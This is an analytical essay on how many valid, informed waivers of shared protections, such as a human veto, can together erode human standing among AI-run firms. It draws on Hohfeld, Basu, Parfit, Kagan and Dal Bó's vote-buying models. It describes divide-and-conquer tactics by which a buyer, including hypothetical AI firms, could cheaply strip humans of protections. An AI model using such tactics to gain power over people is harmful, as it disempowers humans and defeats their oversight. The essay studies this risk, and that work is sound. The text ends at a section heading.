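# When many individually valid waivers add up to a collective loss of human standing

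## What a waiver is and what human standing consists of

A waiver is an act by which the holder of a right releases other people from a duty they owe her. A householder who invites a guest in gives up, for the evening, her claim that he stay out. A patient who agrees to surgery or a defendant who pleads guilty gives up more. In most such cases only the person who waives has much to lose. But some protections work only while enough people hold on to them. Even if each person who gives up her part does so on fair terms, well informed and under no pressure, the protection may disappear for everyone, including those who kept their part. This could matter more in a future where capable AI systems hold property and power alongside humans, since humans might then depend heavily on such protections, and AI systems would often gain when humans give them up.

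In an invented case, a retired bus driver owns one share in a veto. She and many others can together block changes to the rules that protect humans from the AI-run firms that do most of the work where she lives. A firm writes to offer her a sum she would be glad to have in exchange for her share. It correctly explains what the share does and adds that nothing will happen to her if she declines. She thinks about it for a week, works out that her one share will almost certainly change nothing, and accepts. Most of the others accept too, for about the same reason. A year later the veto is gone and the firms get the rules rewritten. She and nearly everyone else who took the money would have voted against that, yet it is hard to find anything wrong with any single letter or signature.

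### Claims, and the power to release them

The usual vocabulary for what she did comes from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who complained in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913) that lawyers used the word "right" for several relations. If X has a *claim* that Y stay off X's land, Y has a duty to X to stay off. The claim and the duty are the same relation, described from each party's side. A *power* is the ability to change legal relations by a voluntary act, as an owner does when she sells or abandons a thing.

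The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rights* puts claims and powers on separate levels. In its example, a computer's owner has a first-level claim that nobody else use the machine. On the second level, she has powers to waive that claim by letting a friend use the computer, annul it by abandoning the computer, or transfer it to someone else. She also has an *immunity*, because other people lack the power to do any of this on her behalf. This report uses *entitlement* for both a claim that others owe its holder something and a holder's power over what others may do.

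Because the levels are separate, a person can in principle have a claim without the power to release it. Such an entitlement is *inalienable*, meaning that its holder cannot give it up even willingly. Theorists disagree about whether such rights can exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that will theorists believe a right's function is to give its holder control over someone else's duty, so they consider an unwaivable right a contradiction. Interest theorists believe rights serve their holders' interests, and being unable to waive the right not to be a slave, for example, may well serve a person's interests.

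The reverse case, having a power without being free to use it, gets less attention but bears directly on the bus driver. Hohfeld imagines a landowner who has promised Y never to sell to Z. The landowner still has the power to sell to Z, but he owes Y a duty not to do what selling requires. A waiver could likewise take full legal effect and still breach a duty that the person waiving owed to someone. Whether holders of a shared protection owe each other such a duty is a substantive moral question, which the effectiveness of their waivers does not settle.

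### Acts that resemble waiving

When a right is transferred, the duty survives but is owed to someone else. Hohfeld describes a transfer as extinguishing one's own interest and creating a corresponding one in another person. If the bus driver sold her share to a neighbour, the neighbour would vote it, but if she waives it, the share no longer counts. Someone who wants the veto gone could buy the shares or collect waivers, but a buyer has to keep holding the shares, while a collector of waivers needs only the signatures.

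When a person delegates, she keeps her entitlement but gives an agent some powers over it. The agent can then change her position, including by waiver. In one criminal case, the trial judge asked defence counsel whether he knew that his client did not qualify for a particular sentence reduction. The lawyer answered, "That is right, Judge," and the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held that the client had waived the reduction.

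Forfeiture is the loss of a right without a decision to give it up. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977), uses the word for rights that people lose through their own fault or error, as a negligent motorist loses a driving licence. In American criminal procedure, it means only failing to assert a right in time, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Olano* (1993) that this differs from waiver, which is intentional. *Away from Waiver*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, points out that a defendant can therefore forfeit a constitutional defence without ever having made an informed choice about it. If a million people lost a protection that way, they could complain that nobody had asked them, a complaint that the bus driver and her fellow holders cannot make.

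A person can also leave a right unused without waiving it. On Feinberg's account, someone who has the right to move to Chicago but stays at home has waived nothing, because nobody else's obligations have changed. Likewise, a shareholder who never votes has waived nothing, because the rule-makers must still ask her. Apathy can weaken a veto too, but an apathetic holder can still use it next time.

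### How long a waiver lasts

A one-off waiver covers a single occasion, as when the householder lets in a guest for dinner. A standing waiver, like the bus driver's, covers every occasion of a certain kind from then on. One-off waivers do limited damage to a shared protection, since every holder has it again at the next decision.

Feinberg also distinguishes three cases by whether the holder can change her mind. A living will, in which someone waives life-prolonging treatment in advance, can be revoked at any time. In the second case, which is imaginary, armed volunteers at a spring festival hunt one another in a forest for an hour. Each has released the others from the duty not to kill him, and nobody can withdraw until the hour is up. In the third, a person contracts to become another's slave permanently, in return for perhaps a million dollars paid in advance to a cause of his choosing.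 Feinberg prefers to call this relinquishing, because the person gives up the right itself and not just its exercise. He thinks the second and third cases differ in degree. American courts do not draw his line between waiving and relinquishing in their basic definition of waiver. The Third Circuit, quoting *Olano*, describes waiver as the intentional "relinquishment or abandonment of a known right".

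Being able to revoke a waiver normally protects the person who made it. In Feinberg's example, a man locks himself in a room, throws away the key and has his food delivered at nine each morning. If he changes his mind at ten, he must wait twenty-three hours, but he can then get his liberty back because he never gave up his right to it. Once a shared protection has lapsed, however, one person can't restore it by revoking her own waiver. Suppose the bus driver could revoke her waiver at any time, and did so the day after the veto lapsed. She would recover one share in a veto that no longer existed. Her waiver would be irrevocable in practice because of what other people had done in the meantime.

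### When a waiver is valid

A valid waiver needs a competent, informed and uncoerced holder. Hohfeld lists some of the corresponding facts for contracts, including that the parties are of age and that neither has wilfully misrepresented an important matter to the other. Criminal procedure sets out the conditions in more detail because the other party is the state. Under the older American rule that *Away from Waiver* describes, the state had to show that a defendant gave up his defences deliberately, that he knew the consequences and the alternatives, and that the state had done nothing to make insisting on his rights more burdensome than giving them up. According to the American Bar Association's handbook *Criminal Procedure in Practice* (2018), courts also consider the accused's background, experience and conduct, and start from a presumption that he did not waive his rights.

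A bad bargain is sometimes evidence that the consent to it was defective. Samuel Adams, whom Feinberg quotes, reasoned roughly this way when he wrote of men renouncing their natural rights through "fear, fraud, or mistake". The inference has some force when a person sells himself into slavery. It seems much weaker when someone accepts money for one share among very many, because she may have understood her situation well.

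The rest of this report covers only waivers that meet all the conditions, including the demanding one about what a person loses by refusing. Real offers from AI systems to humans might often fail these conditions, through manipulation or through pressure on people with little money, but the law already treats the resulting waivers as void. The case that needs explaining is the one where the waivers are valid, so the law can't respond this way.

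### What humans would have to lose

*Human standing* is the protected position of humans in a legal and political order that they share with AI systems: the rights, powers and resources that others must respect even when humans cannot enforce them. It would probably have at least four parts:

- legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and to go to court over them;
- votes and vetoes, which are powers in Hohfeld's sense;
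- property, a bundle of claims, powers and immunities like those in the computer example;
- a say over rules that affect humans, such as a duty on rule-makers to consult them.

Standing is a good deal less than dominance. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "peaceful human disempowerment" in which humans lose much of their relative share of wealth, prestige and decision-making authority, without violence and without losing all their rights. Humans in that world would no longer be in charge, but they could still have standing. (The literature on gradual disempowerment, the slow drift of influence away from humans without any takeover, deals with the larger loss.)

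People now rely on leverage as well as entitlements, since workers can strike and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Several writers expect advanced AI to remove much of this leverage. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) uses a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula that calculates total output by multiplying the contributions of different inputs. In that model, human wages fall as the productivity of artificial general intelligence (AGI) rises relative to that of human labour. If AGI substitutes fully for human labour, employment may become obsolete except where creativity, ethical judgment or social intelligence still gives people an advantage. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) adds that AGI would then behave as capital, which scales without wages or collective bargaining, so wage labour could no longer support the social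 contract. Both papers describe what would follow if substitution went that far, without showing that it will. If machines also take over policing and war, people would lose the leverage that comes from force too.

Humans would then be in a position like that of pensioners. *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in, where someone with few skills to offer mostly cares that the inhabitants are law-abiding enough to respect her property. Another post on the blog, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, concedes that everyone else could in principle agree to dispossess any small group, including retirees.

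Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that even AI systems far more capable than humans would have reason not to expropriate them. He describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement each party keeps to because it expects the others to. Expropriating humans, even those who live purely off their assets, would on his account weaken property rights in general and so threaten the AI systems' own holdings. He makes the same case in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, replies that AI systems could respect each other's property and exclude humans, much as humans never recognised dodos' property rights and until fairly recently ignored those of people from other cultures. The reply has force, since a focal point does not determine whom the arrangement covers. How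 far it succeeds probably depends on how entangled human and AI holdings are under one body of law. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes creating that entanglement by giving AI systems rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, so that both sides gain more from repeated small dealings than from attacking each other.

The problem of waivers does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. A forum post, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, sets out the underlying calculation, in which a powerful creature would seem to gain from taking a human's property when the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds what the human could produce with it. Once human output is close to nothing, only the cost of stealing protects the human, and respected entitlements are a large part of that cost. A waiver removes it, because taking what the holder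 has released is not stealing. Even if Assadi is entirely right, his argument protects humans against expropriation but leaves them free to sign their protections away, and the contract rights that Salib and Goldstein favour would give AI systems a lawful way to ask them to do so.

### The veto example

The numbers in the bus driver's case are also invented. One million people each hold one share in a human veto over changes to the rules that protect them. While the veto stands, nobody can change those rules without the holders' consent. Each share obliges the rule-makers to seek its holder's consent and count her answer, and waiving the share releases them from that duty. A waiver applies to all later changes and, in the basic version, is irrevocable.

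The veto lapses when holders have waived 600,000 shares. This number is the *threshold*, the point at which a shared protection stops working. Each of the million people then loses the equivalent of $10,000, whether or not she waived her share. The total loss is equivalent to $10 billion. If waiving stops exactly at the threshold, $4 billion of that falls on the 400,000 people who kept their shares.

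In Hohfeld's terms, each holder has a power over her own share and over nobody else's. Together the million holders have an immunity, because the rule-makers cannot alter their position without their consent. No individual holder has the power to give up that immunity (whether the holders might have it as a group is a separate question). But when 600,000 of them waive their own shares, as each has the power to do, the immunity ends. This is an *aggregate loss*, a worsening of everyone's position that many waivers cause together and no single waiver causes alone.

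## Can waivers that harm no one singly cause harm together?

The bus driver worked out that her one share would almost certainly change nothing, and she was probably right. So were most of the others who took the money. Together they still lost the veto, at a cost of $10 billion. If each waiver left everyone else as well off as before, it is hard to see how the sum of them could leave anyone worse off. Three claims that each look plausible turn out to conflict:

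- Each waiver leaves everyone except the person who signs it exactly as well off as before.
- A person who stays exactly as well off through every step of a series is as well off at the end as she was at the start.
- All the waivers together leave everyone worse off.

Suppose the holders sign one after another. By the first claim, a holder's position changes only when she herself signs, and she then gains the payment. By the second, she should therefore finish better off than she started, which contradicts the third. Anyone who thinks the loss is real has to reject one of the first two claims or find a case that this step-by-step reasoning does not cover.

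### Basu's large numbers argument

Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, looks for such cases. Most economists accept what he calls the principle of free contract: the government should not stop adults from voluntarily making a contract that has no bad effects on anyone outside it. This seems to follow from the Pareto principle, which holds that a change is desirable if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off (a *Pareto improvement*). Basu accepts the Pareto principle but wants to show that it does not always support free contract.

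Several of Basu's examples are waivers. Until the 1930s, American firms commonly made new workers sign "yellow dog" contracts, in which they gave up the right to join a union. Basu also imagines a firm that offers excellent pay but openly reserves the right to sexually harass its staff, so anyone who takes the job gives up protection against that harassment.

In his model each person either signs such a contract, written 1, or refuses it, written 0. He wants the model to have two properties:

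- *Property 1:* whether person *j* signs makes no difference to the utility of any other person *i*, whatever the rest do.
- *Property 2:* for some group of people, there is a person outside it who is worse off if everyone in the group signs than if nobody in it does, with everyone outside the group refusing.

Property 1 means that the principle of free contract applies to each contract taken singly. Property 2 means that the contracts together cause a loss. The two properties are incompatible in a finite population with ordinary utilities, because people can sign one at a time until the whole group has signed, and if no signature along the way does harm, all of them together can't either.

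Basu first escapes the contradiction with an infinite population, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Person *i*'s utility is

- *h* + *g*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) if only finitely many people sign,
- *l* + *g*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) if infinitely many people sign,

where *l* is lower than *h*, *x*ᵢ is *i*'s own choice, and *g*ᵢ is what that choice is worth to *i* privately. One more signature never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so Property 1 holds. But if all the odd-numbered people sign, every even-numbered person drops from *h* to *l*, so Property 2 holds as well.

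Suppose the odd-numbered people privately prefer to sign and the even-numbered people prefer to refuse. Since nobody's choice affects whether the total is infinite, each person follows that preference, so all the odd-numbered people sign and all the even-numbered people refuse. This is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which nobody could do better by changing only his own choice. If each signer's private gain is less than the difference between *h* and *l*, everyone would have been better off under a ban, including the signers. With a difference of $10,000, as in the veto example, someone who signed for $100 would end up $9,900 worse off than under a ban.

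The obvious objection is that no population is infinite. Basu acknowledges that the philosopher David Lewis pressed him on this point, and he offers a second version for finite groups, which gives up the second of the three claims above. He observes that most people are indifferent between coffee with *n* grains of sugar and coffee with *n* + 1, for any *n*, but not between coffee with no sugar and coffee with several spoonfuls. If they strictly prefer A to B and B to C, they also strictly prefer A to C, but if they are indifferent between A and B and between B and C, they need not be indifferent between A and C. Economists call such preferences *quasi-transitive*.

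Waivers that harm no one singly can cause harm together with only three people. In this example, each person prefers to sign, whatever the others do. Each doesn't notice if only one other person signs but does notice if both do, and each would rather nobody signed, (0,0,0), than all three did, (1,1,1).

| Change | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) to (1,0,0) | better | same | same |
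| (1,0,0) to (1,1,0) | same | better | same |
| (1,1,0) to (1,1,1) | same | same | better |
| (0,0,0) to (1,1,1) | worse | worse | worse |

Each of the three signatures is a Pareto improvement, but together they leave everyone worse off than at the start. Returning to the start would also be a Pareto improvement, so the improvements form a cycle and no outcome is best by the Pareto standard. Basu's version of the Pareto principle therefore makes an exception for cases where applying it repeatedly leaves everyone worse off.

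It is less clear how far this helps with the veto. A person may be unable to tell two cups of coffee apart, but a loss of $10,000 is made up of cents, and each cent is a loss whether or not anyone notices it. Basu also considers basing social decisions on "subliminal" preferences, a fully consistent ranking that might lie beneath the differences a person can notice. On any such ranking (1,1,1) is a bad result, though he grants that using it means overruling what people report. But if such a ranking exists, at least one of the signatures made somebody slightly worse off without her noticing, so the first claim was false and the puzzle is about very small harms. Basu claims only to have shown that aggregate losses of this kind are logically possible. He says it would take a realistic economic model to establish whether a ban on yellow dog contracts fits the argument.

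### Judging rules instead of single acts

Even so, the three-person case shows why a rule can need a different justification from a decision about one contract. An act-consequentialist, who judges each act by its own results, would advise each of the three to sign. A rule-consequentialist, who judges rules by the results of everyone's following them, would choose "never sign" over "always sign", because all three would do better.

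Legislators are in the second adviser's position, since they mostly make rules for classes of cases. Under a ban, letting one person sign a waiver would be a Pareto improvement. But if legislators granted every exception that passed that test on its own, everyone would be worse off than under the ban.

A ban on these grounds also implies nothing about whether the people who want to sign are mistaken. If a worker accepts a dangerous job for extra money, Basu thinks the state has no business stopping him for his own sake. What could justify stopping him is the effect of many such contracts on other workers, especially those who most dislike the danger. In the same way, a court that looked only at the bus driver's letter would find no reason to void it, and a legislature that looked at a million letters might. (The gap between the two also gives a buyer an opening: Neeman (1999), in *The Freedom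 to Contract and the Free-Rider Problem*, identifies situations where one party can manipulate a large group by offering its members contracts that promote free-riding.)

### Harms too small to notice

Basu credits Derek Parfit with first distinguishing the morality of a single act from the morality of a large number of such acts. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turned a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together they left the victim in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on every machine. The victims suffer as much as before, but none of these "Harmless Torturers" makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

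Parfit points out that two natural beliefs about such cases cannot both be true. The first is that pain cannot get worse by an amount the sufferer could never notice. The second is that "at least as bad as" is transitive: if pain A is at least as bad as pain B, and B is at least as bad as C, then A is at least as bad as C. Together they imply that after a thousand unnoticeable steps the victim is in no more pain than at the start. Basu gives up transitivity in his finite game. Parfit rejects the first belief instead, because he thinks people can make small mistakes about how much they mind a pain.

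Parfit argues that the torturers act wrongly whether or not unnoticeable harms are real, but for different reasons. If such harms are real, each torturer inflicts a thousand of them at once, and they add up to as much suffering as he used to inflict on one victim. If they are not real, each acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together inflicts great suffering. To separate these explanations, Parfit imagines that only one torturer turns up for work, on a day when the victims already have fairly severe pain from natural causes. This torturer turns each switch once, with no noticeable effect, knowing that nobody will add more. Parfit is inclined to think he acts wrongly, but knows many people who disagree, so he prefers to rest his case on what groups do together.

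Parfit later took that back. In his rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he says that the mistake was his, and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we together do. If that is right, the case against the bus driver's waiver has to rest on the effects of her waiver alone.

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to make such a case for all collective harms. He thinks that if a whole series of steps makes a felt difference, at least one step must too. Suppose someone asks the torture victim at each setting whether he is in pain. He answers no with no switches on and yes with a thousand on, so somewhere in between his answer must change, if only from a confident no to a hesitant one. Kagan takes a change in spontaneous reports to show a change in what the victim feels. The victim may not detect this change by comparing two neighbouring settings directly. It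 might appear only when he compares each with no current at all, or as a report of mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten.

Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). According to Mark Budolfson's *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018), she objects to the arguments that every collective case contains thresholds at which something morally important changes. The step from reports to feelings does look weak. A man on the border between discomfort and pain might answer differently at two moments while the current stays the same, so a different answer after one more switch need not mean that the switch hurt him. A small change in how often he reports discomfort is better evidence, but someone who doubts that pain can change unnoticeably may also doubt that this is a change in pain.

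For someone who cares only about expected results, the dispute may matter less than it seems. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post responding to Nefsky, holds that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger large ones, and that the expected results are about the same either way. This seems right if each act does one or the other, but Nefsky challenges that assumption.

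### The expected cost of one waiver

The veto has a threshold, which makes it what Kagan calls a triggering case. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A shopper who knows only this has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of her purchase is that one more chicken is ordered. More generally, if *n* acts together do harm *B* and good *g*, and each act is equally likely to be the trigger, the expected value of one act is (*g* − *B*)/*n*. This is negative whenever the total harm exceeds the total good. Nye, in *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, describes the same approach to environmental damage, where a small risk of causing great harm can outweigh what a person gains from the act.

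In the veto example, the number of other holders who waive can be anything from zero to 999,999. A waiver is *pivotal* if the threshold would not have been reached without it, so the bus driver's waiver is pivotal only if exactly 599,999 others waive. If she thinks every number is equally likely, the chance of this is 1 in 1,000,000. Her own expected loss from waiving is $10,000 divided by a million, or $0.01. The expected loss to everyone together is $10 billion divided by a million, or $10,000, nearly all of which falls on other people.

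If she cares only about herself, she should accept any offer above one cent. If she gives everyone's losses equal weight, she should refuse unless the waiver does at least $10,000 of expected good. The payment doesn't count towards that, since it only moves money from the firm to her. The firms' gain from changing the rules does count, so she should waive if the new rules are worth more than $10 billion to them.

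Much depends on what she believes about the others. The same arithmetic gives very different results for other beliefs she might have.

| Belief about the other 999,999 holders | Chance that her waiver is pivotal | Expected cost to her | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of waivers is equally likely | 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.01 | $10,000 |
| Any number from 550,000 to 650,000 is equally likely | about 1 in 100,000 | about $0.10 | about $100,000 |
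| Each holder independently has a 60% chance of waiving | about 1 in 1,200 | about $8 | about $8 million |
| Each holder independently has a 59% chance of waiving | less than 1 in 10⁹⁰ | practically zero | practically zero |
| Exactly 700,000 will waive | zero | zero | zero |

The large numbers explain the odd-looking drop between 60% and 59%. At 59% she should expect about 590,000 waivers, give or take roughly 500, and 600,000 is far outside that range. Real people influence one another, and nobody would know their willingness to waive so precisely, so these two cases are extremes. But they show that being fairly sure of the count can make the expected cost much larger or much smaller than $10,000.

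Kagan accepts this. If a reliable caller tells the shopper that 66 other people will buy chickens today, she knows that buying hers does no harm, because 67 is not a multiple of 25. He regards such calls as rare. Budolfson thinks that people in real collective problems usually do have information of this kind. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if sales passed 18,000. One extra sale has virtually no chance of changing how many he prints, although there is a precise threshold. Budolfson believes that meat supply chains contain similar buffers, and that the same reasoning applies to an election when voters know that one candidate is well ahead. The chance of 1/*n* is right only for someone with no evidence about how far away the threshold is.

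This seems to me the stronger position on the arithmetic, but how much it excuses the bus driver is a separate matter.

She had a letter, a week to think and no published count, so she probably knew less about the total than someone who buys a product with years of sales behind it. A firm could change that by credibly announcing that it would keep collecting until it had 700,000 waivers. The expected cost of each waiver would then fall to almost nothing, but the holders would still lose $10 billion.

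In that case no waiver is pivotal, since the veto would have lapsed even if any one of them had been withheld. (If exactly 600,000 people waive, all 600,000 waivers are pivotal, including the first to arrive.) Parfit has a simpler example, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither makes a difference, given what the other does, yet both clearly act wrongly. Parfit says this is because they kill him together.

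Parfit defines the group who together do harm as the smallest group whose members would have prevented it by all acting differently. This definition doesn't pick out a single group in the veto case, because any 100,001 of the 700,000 could have saved the veto by keeping their shares. He notices the same problem when five people stand on a platform to raise a lift and four would be enough, and concludes that such cases turn on what each person knew or had reason to believe. A holder who signs after the veto has lapsed adds nothing to the loss and can know it, but the 700,000 who sign before anyone has seen a count can't know whether their own waivers add to it.

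*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), another blog post, defends the excuse in one kind of case. If everyone else is determined to cause the harm whatever one person does, it is sensible to let that person off, and the fault lies with the others. The trouble comes when everyone follows the same moral theory correctly and they cause the harm between them. The veto could go that way. Suppose each holder is confident that hardly anyone will waive. Then waiving seems harmless, even to someone who cares about everybody equally, and if all of them act on that thought the veto is gone. Nefsky has looked for a reason to cooperate that would survive this, and one of her papers has the title *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference*. (Whether the holders who kept their shares could complain of being wronged is a further question.)

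### Three shapes of aggregate loss

Much of this disagreement comes from treating different kinds of loss alike. In the veto example, the whole loss happens at once, when the number of waivers reaches a **threshold**. Kagan's calculation and Budolfson's objection to it both apply to this kind of loss, because both are about the chance of reaching a particular number. Parfit's two gunmen are also relevant, since there can be far more waivers than the loss requires.

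A loss can also build up by **steady accumulation**. Suppose the shares paid for a common legal defence, and each waiver took one cent's worth of protection from each of the million people. One waiver would then cost the group $10,000, the same figure as before, but with certainty. Similarly, in Parfit's commuter example, someone who drives instead of taking the bus when the roads are full might delay a thousand people by two seconds each, or more than half an hour in total. His fishermen, who each take a little too much from a shared lake, are another example, although Kagan prefers to treat a fish population as having a point at which it collapses.

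Calculating this kind of cost doesn't require a probability. Gesang, in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, discusses a calculation for greenhouse gases that divides one quantity of emissions by the total and multiplies the result by the total harm. He notes that this is not an expected-utility analysis. Budolfson's buffers are therefore irrelevant, and knowing how many others have waived gives the bus driver no excuse. Basu's argument is not needed either. Each contract has a bad effect on people outside it, so the principle of free contract never covered it. The first of the three conflicting claims is false, and seems true only because people round a cent down to zero.

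Losses by **imperceptible increments** are harder to find among legal rights. They arise only where something matters because of how people experience it, such as how attentively officials listen to a human complainant. If each waiver made officials very slightly less attentive, complainants might never notice the effect of any one waiver, but a million could still leave people feeling ignored. Basu's quasi-transitive preferences and Parfit's torturers fit best here, and the dispute between Kagan and Nefsky makes a practical difference. If Kagan is right, some of those waivers did change how a complainant felt, and each waiver has an expected harm. If he is wrong, an objection to the waivers has to appeal either to harms that nobody can feel or to their combined effect.

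The parts of human standing probably differ in whether waivers harm them gradually or only at a threshold. Votes and vetoes tend to have thresholds, shared resources wear down steadily, and the experience of being consulted may fade in steps too small to notice. One protection can also combine both patterns, as Kagan expects many real cases to do. Rule-makers who saw that holders had waived 500,000 shares might already take the veto less seriously, and then the waivers below the threshold would do harm as well. The difference matters for any rule about waiving, because if the veto keeps its full force until the threshold, the first 599,999 waivers do no harm provided that no more follow. If the protection wears down steadily, even the first waiver does the others some harm.

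## How one buyer can collect waivers cheaply

If one person owned the whole veto and stood to lose $10 billion by giving it up, she would not sell it for less. When a million people each hold a share, the price can fall to $6 billion, a few million dollars or almost nothing, depending on how the firm words its letters and what the holders can do together.

Economists call this *contracting with externalities*: one party makes separate offers to many people, and each person's loss depends on how many others accept. Each person will want compensation for the loss her own signature causes her. She has no reason to ask for compensation for the damage it does to everyone else, and they are not parties to her contract. A buyer uses *divide and conquer* when it makes its offers separately so that each holder accepts terms that the holders would all refuse if they decided together.

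### A promise that never comes due

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) gives the starkest example. Three neighbours jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it for very little and cover it with houses, and the sale needs two of their three votes. Each neighbour would lose, say, $10,000 if the sale went through, so without a further offer all three would vote no. Before the vote, the developer promises each neighbour slightly more than that loss, say $10,001, but only if he votes yes and his vote is pivotal, meaning that exactly one other neighbour also votes yes.

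| Other neighbours voting yes | He votes no | He votes yes, without the offer | He votes yes, with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One | $0 | −$10,000 | +$1 |
| Two | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |

Without the offer, voting no is never worse for him than voting yes, and in one case it is better. Game theorists call such a choice *weakly dominant*. The offer changes only the middle row, but that makes yes weakly dominant instead. The other two neighbours are in the same position, so all three vote yes. No single neighbour could then have saved the green space by switching, so nobody's vote was pivotal, the developer owes nothing, and the neighbours have lost $30,000 between them.

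The developer has told no lies and kept her word, and each neighbour can understand the offer perfectly and still have no better reply than yes. She would make the same offer for a gain of only $100, although the deal would destroy far more value than it created. A single owner facing the whole $30,000 loss would have refused. Dal Bó shows that the result holds for a committee of any size and any majority rule short of unanimity. If the vote had to be unanimous, any one neighbour could block the deal, so the developer would have to pay everyone.

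In the veto example, the firm would promise to pay each of the million holders $10,001 if her waiver were pivotal. Waivers are pivotal only if exactly 600,000 people waive, in which case the firm would owe 600,000 payments, or about $6 billion. If all million waive, the firm owes nothing, and 400,000 of them would have to change their minds before it owed anything.

The bus driver no longer needs to guess how many others will waive, because the buyer has promised to pay her more than she would lose in the one case where her waiver causes the loss. The promise does not offset what the other 999,999 people would lose.

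### What the result depends on

People might not sign for a promise that will almost certainly pay nothing. In the table, the neighbour is indifferent in two rows out of three, and if he expects both others to vote no, he loses nothing by voting no too. A later version of the model, Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2004), removes the indifference by adding a penny for any yes vote, whether or not it decides the outcome, so voting yes is better whatever the others do. For the veto, a penny each comes to $10,000, the same amount that one holder loses.

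A penny is enough only if people don't mind signing. Dal Bó also considers voters who dislike voting yes whatever the outcome, out of conscience or because constituents will punish them for it. The buyer has to compensate these voters even when their vote wouldn't change the result. If signing bothered each holder as much as losing $5 would, the firm could collect just over 600,000 waivers for about $3 million. That is far more than $10,000, but still very little compared with a $10 billion loss.

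The holders must also believe that the firm could pay. Dal Bó assumes that voters ignore any set of promises that adds up to more than the buyer stands to gain. Under that assumption, the developer in his three-person case can still succeed at almost no cost if her gain exceeds the combined losses of some pair of neighbours, who would form a majority. By the same reasoning, a firm that the holders believe has $6 billion at stake would never have to spend it. This gives the buyer a reason to look rich and eager, though buyers usually avoid looking either.

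In the published version, *Bribing Voters* (2007), Dal Bó identifies the ability to reward decisive votes differently as a key condition. If the developer can offer only a flat price for each yes vote, or can't see individual votes and can pay only according to the result, she has to compensate two neighbours in full to be sure of winning. In the veto case, the firm would likewise have to pay out about $6 billion. It would still go ahead if the new rules were worth, say, $7 billion to it, and the holders would lose $10 billion. A firm willing to take some risk might pay much less, since Neeman found that small flat payments tend to succeed in large groups whose members are unsure of one another. Waivers are also harder than votes to keep secret from the buyer, because a waiver is addressed to the party it releases.

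Promising one another to vote no does not protect the three neighbours, because with the penny included, each still does better by voting yes. Binding contracts do help. The neighbours could agree in advance that anyone who votes no will receive a payment from each of the others, and by raising that payment they could increase the developer's costs to as much as her entire gain. This takes money and a means of enforcement, and Dal Bó suggests that political parties may provide legislators with something similar.

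The neighbours could also protect themselves by changing the voting rule. In Dal Bó's extended game, they first hear the offers and then vote secretly on whether to require unanimity for the sale. The vote has to be secret, or the developer could buy it as well. If the switch itself needs unanimous support, she can block it by compensating one neighbour, and the sale then goes through at no further cost. If a simple majority can make the switch, she must compensate two. If any one neighbour can insist on it, she has to compensate all three, and no sale that does more harm than good can go ahead. But that gives every neighbour a veto over everything, and Dal Bó doubts that a real committee with mixed preferences could work that way. (Pooling, where holders can waive only by a joint decision, is another way to bind them.)

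### Why a buyer may want more waivers than it needs

Dal Bó's holders end up with almost nothing partly because the buyer can make payment depend on how everyone votes. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, rule out such offers and allow only a fixed payment for each yes vote. They also assume that when offers could lead to several stable outcomes, the members settle on the one where the proposal is least likely to pass. This is a weaker kind of collusion than a binding contract, since each member still votes in his own interest.

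In the simplest example, a proposal needs two votes out of three. Each member privately knows his loss, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the buyer pays only two members, each one's vote decides the outcome whenever the other accepts. To be certain that both accept, she must offer each the largest possible loss, 1, for a total of 2. If she pays all three instead, each can expect that his vote may not matter.

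Suppose each member accepts when his loss is below some cutoff *v*. The chance that exactly one of the other two accepts is 2*v*(1 − *v*). A member whose loss is exactly *v* therefore expects to lose 2*v*²(1 − *v*) by accepting, which is at most 8/27, when *v* is two-thirds. Offering each member slightly more than 8/27 rules out every outcome in which some members hold out. The three payments total about 8/9, less than half the price of buying two votes.

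With larger committees, the cheapest plan is always to pay at least about 1.5 times as many members as the proposal needs, or every member if there are fewer than that. If the million holders' losses varied in this way, the firm would do best to make offers to at least 900,000 of them, although it needs only 600,000 waivers. The authorities might mistake such a wide offer for generosity, when the firm chose it as the cheapest way to avoid needing any particular holder's waiver.

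### Naked exclusion

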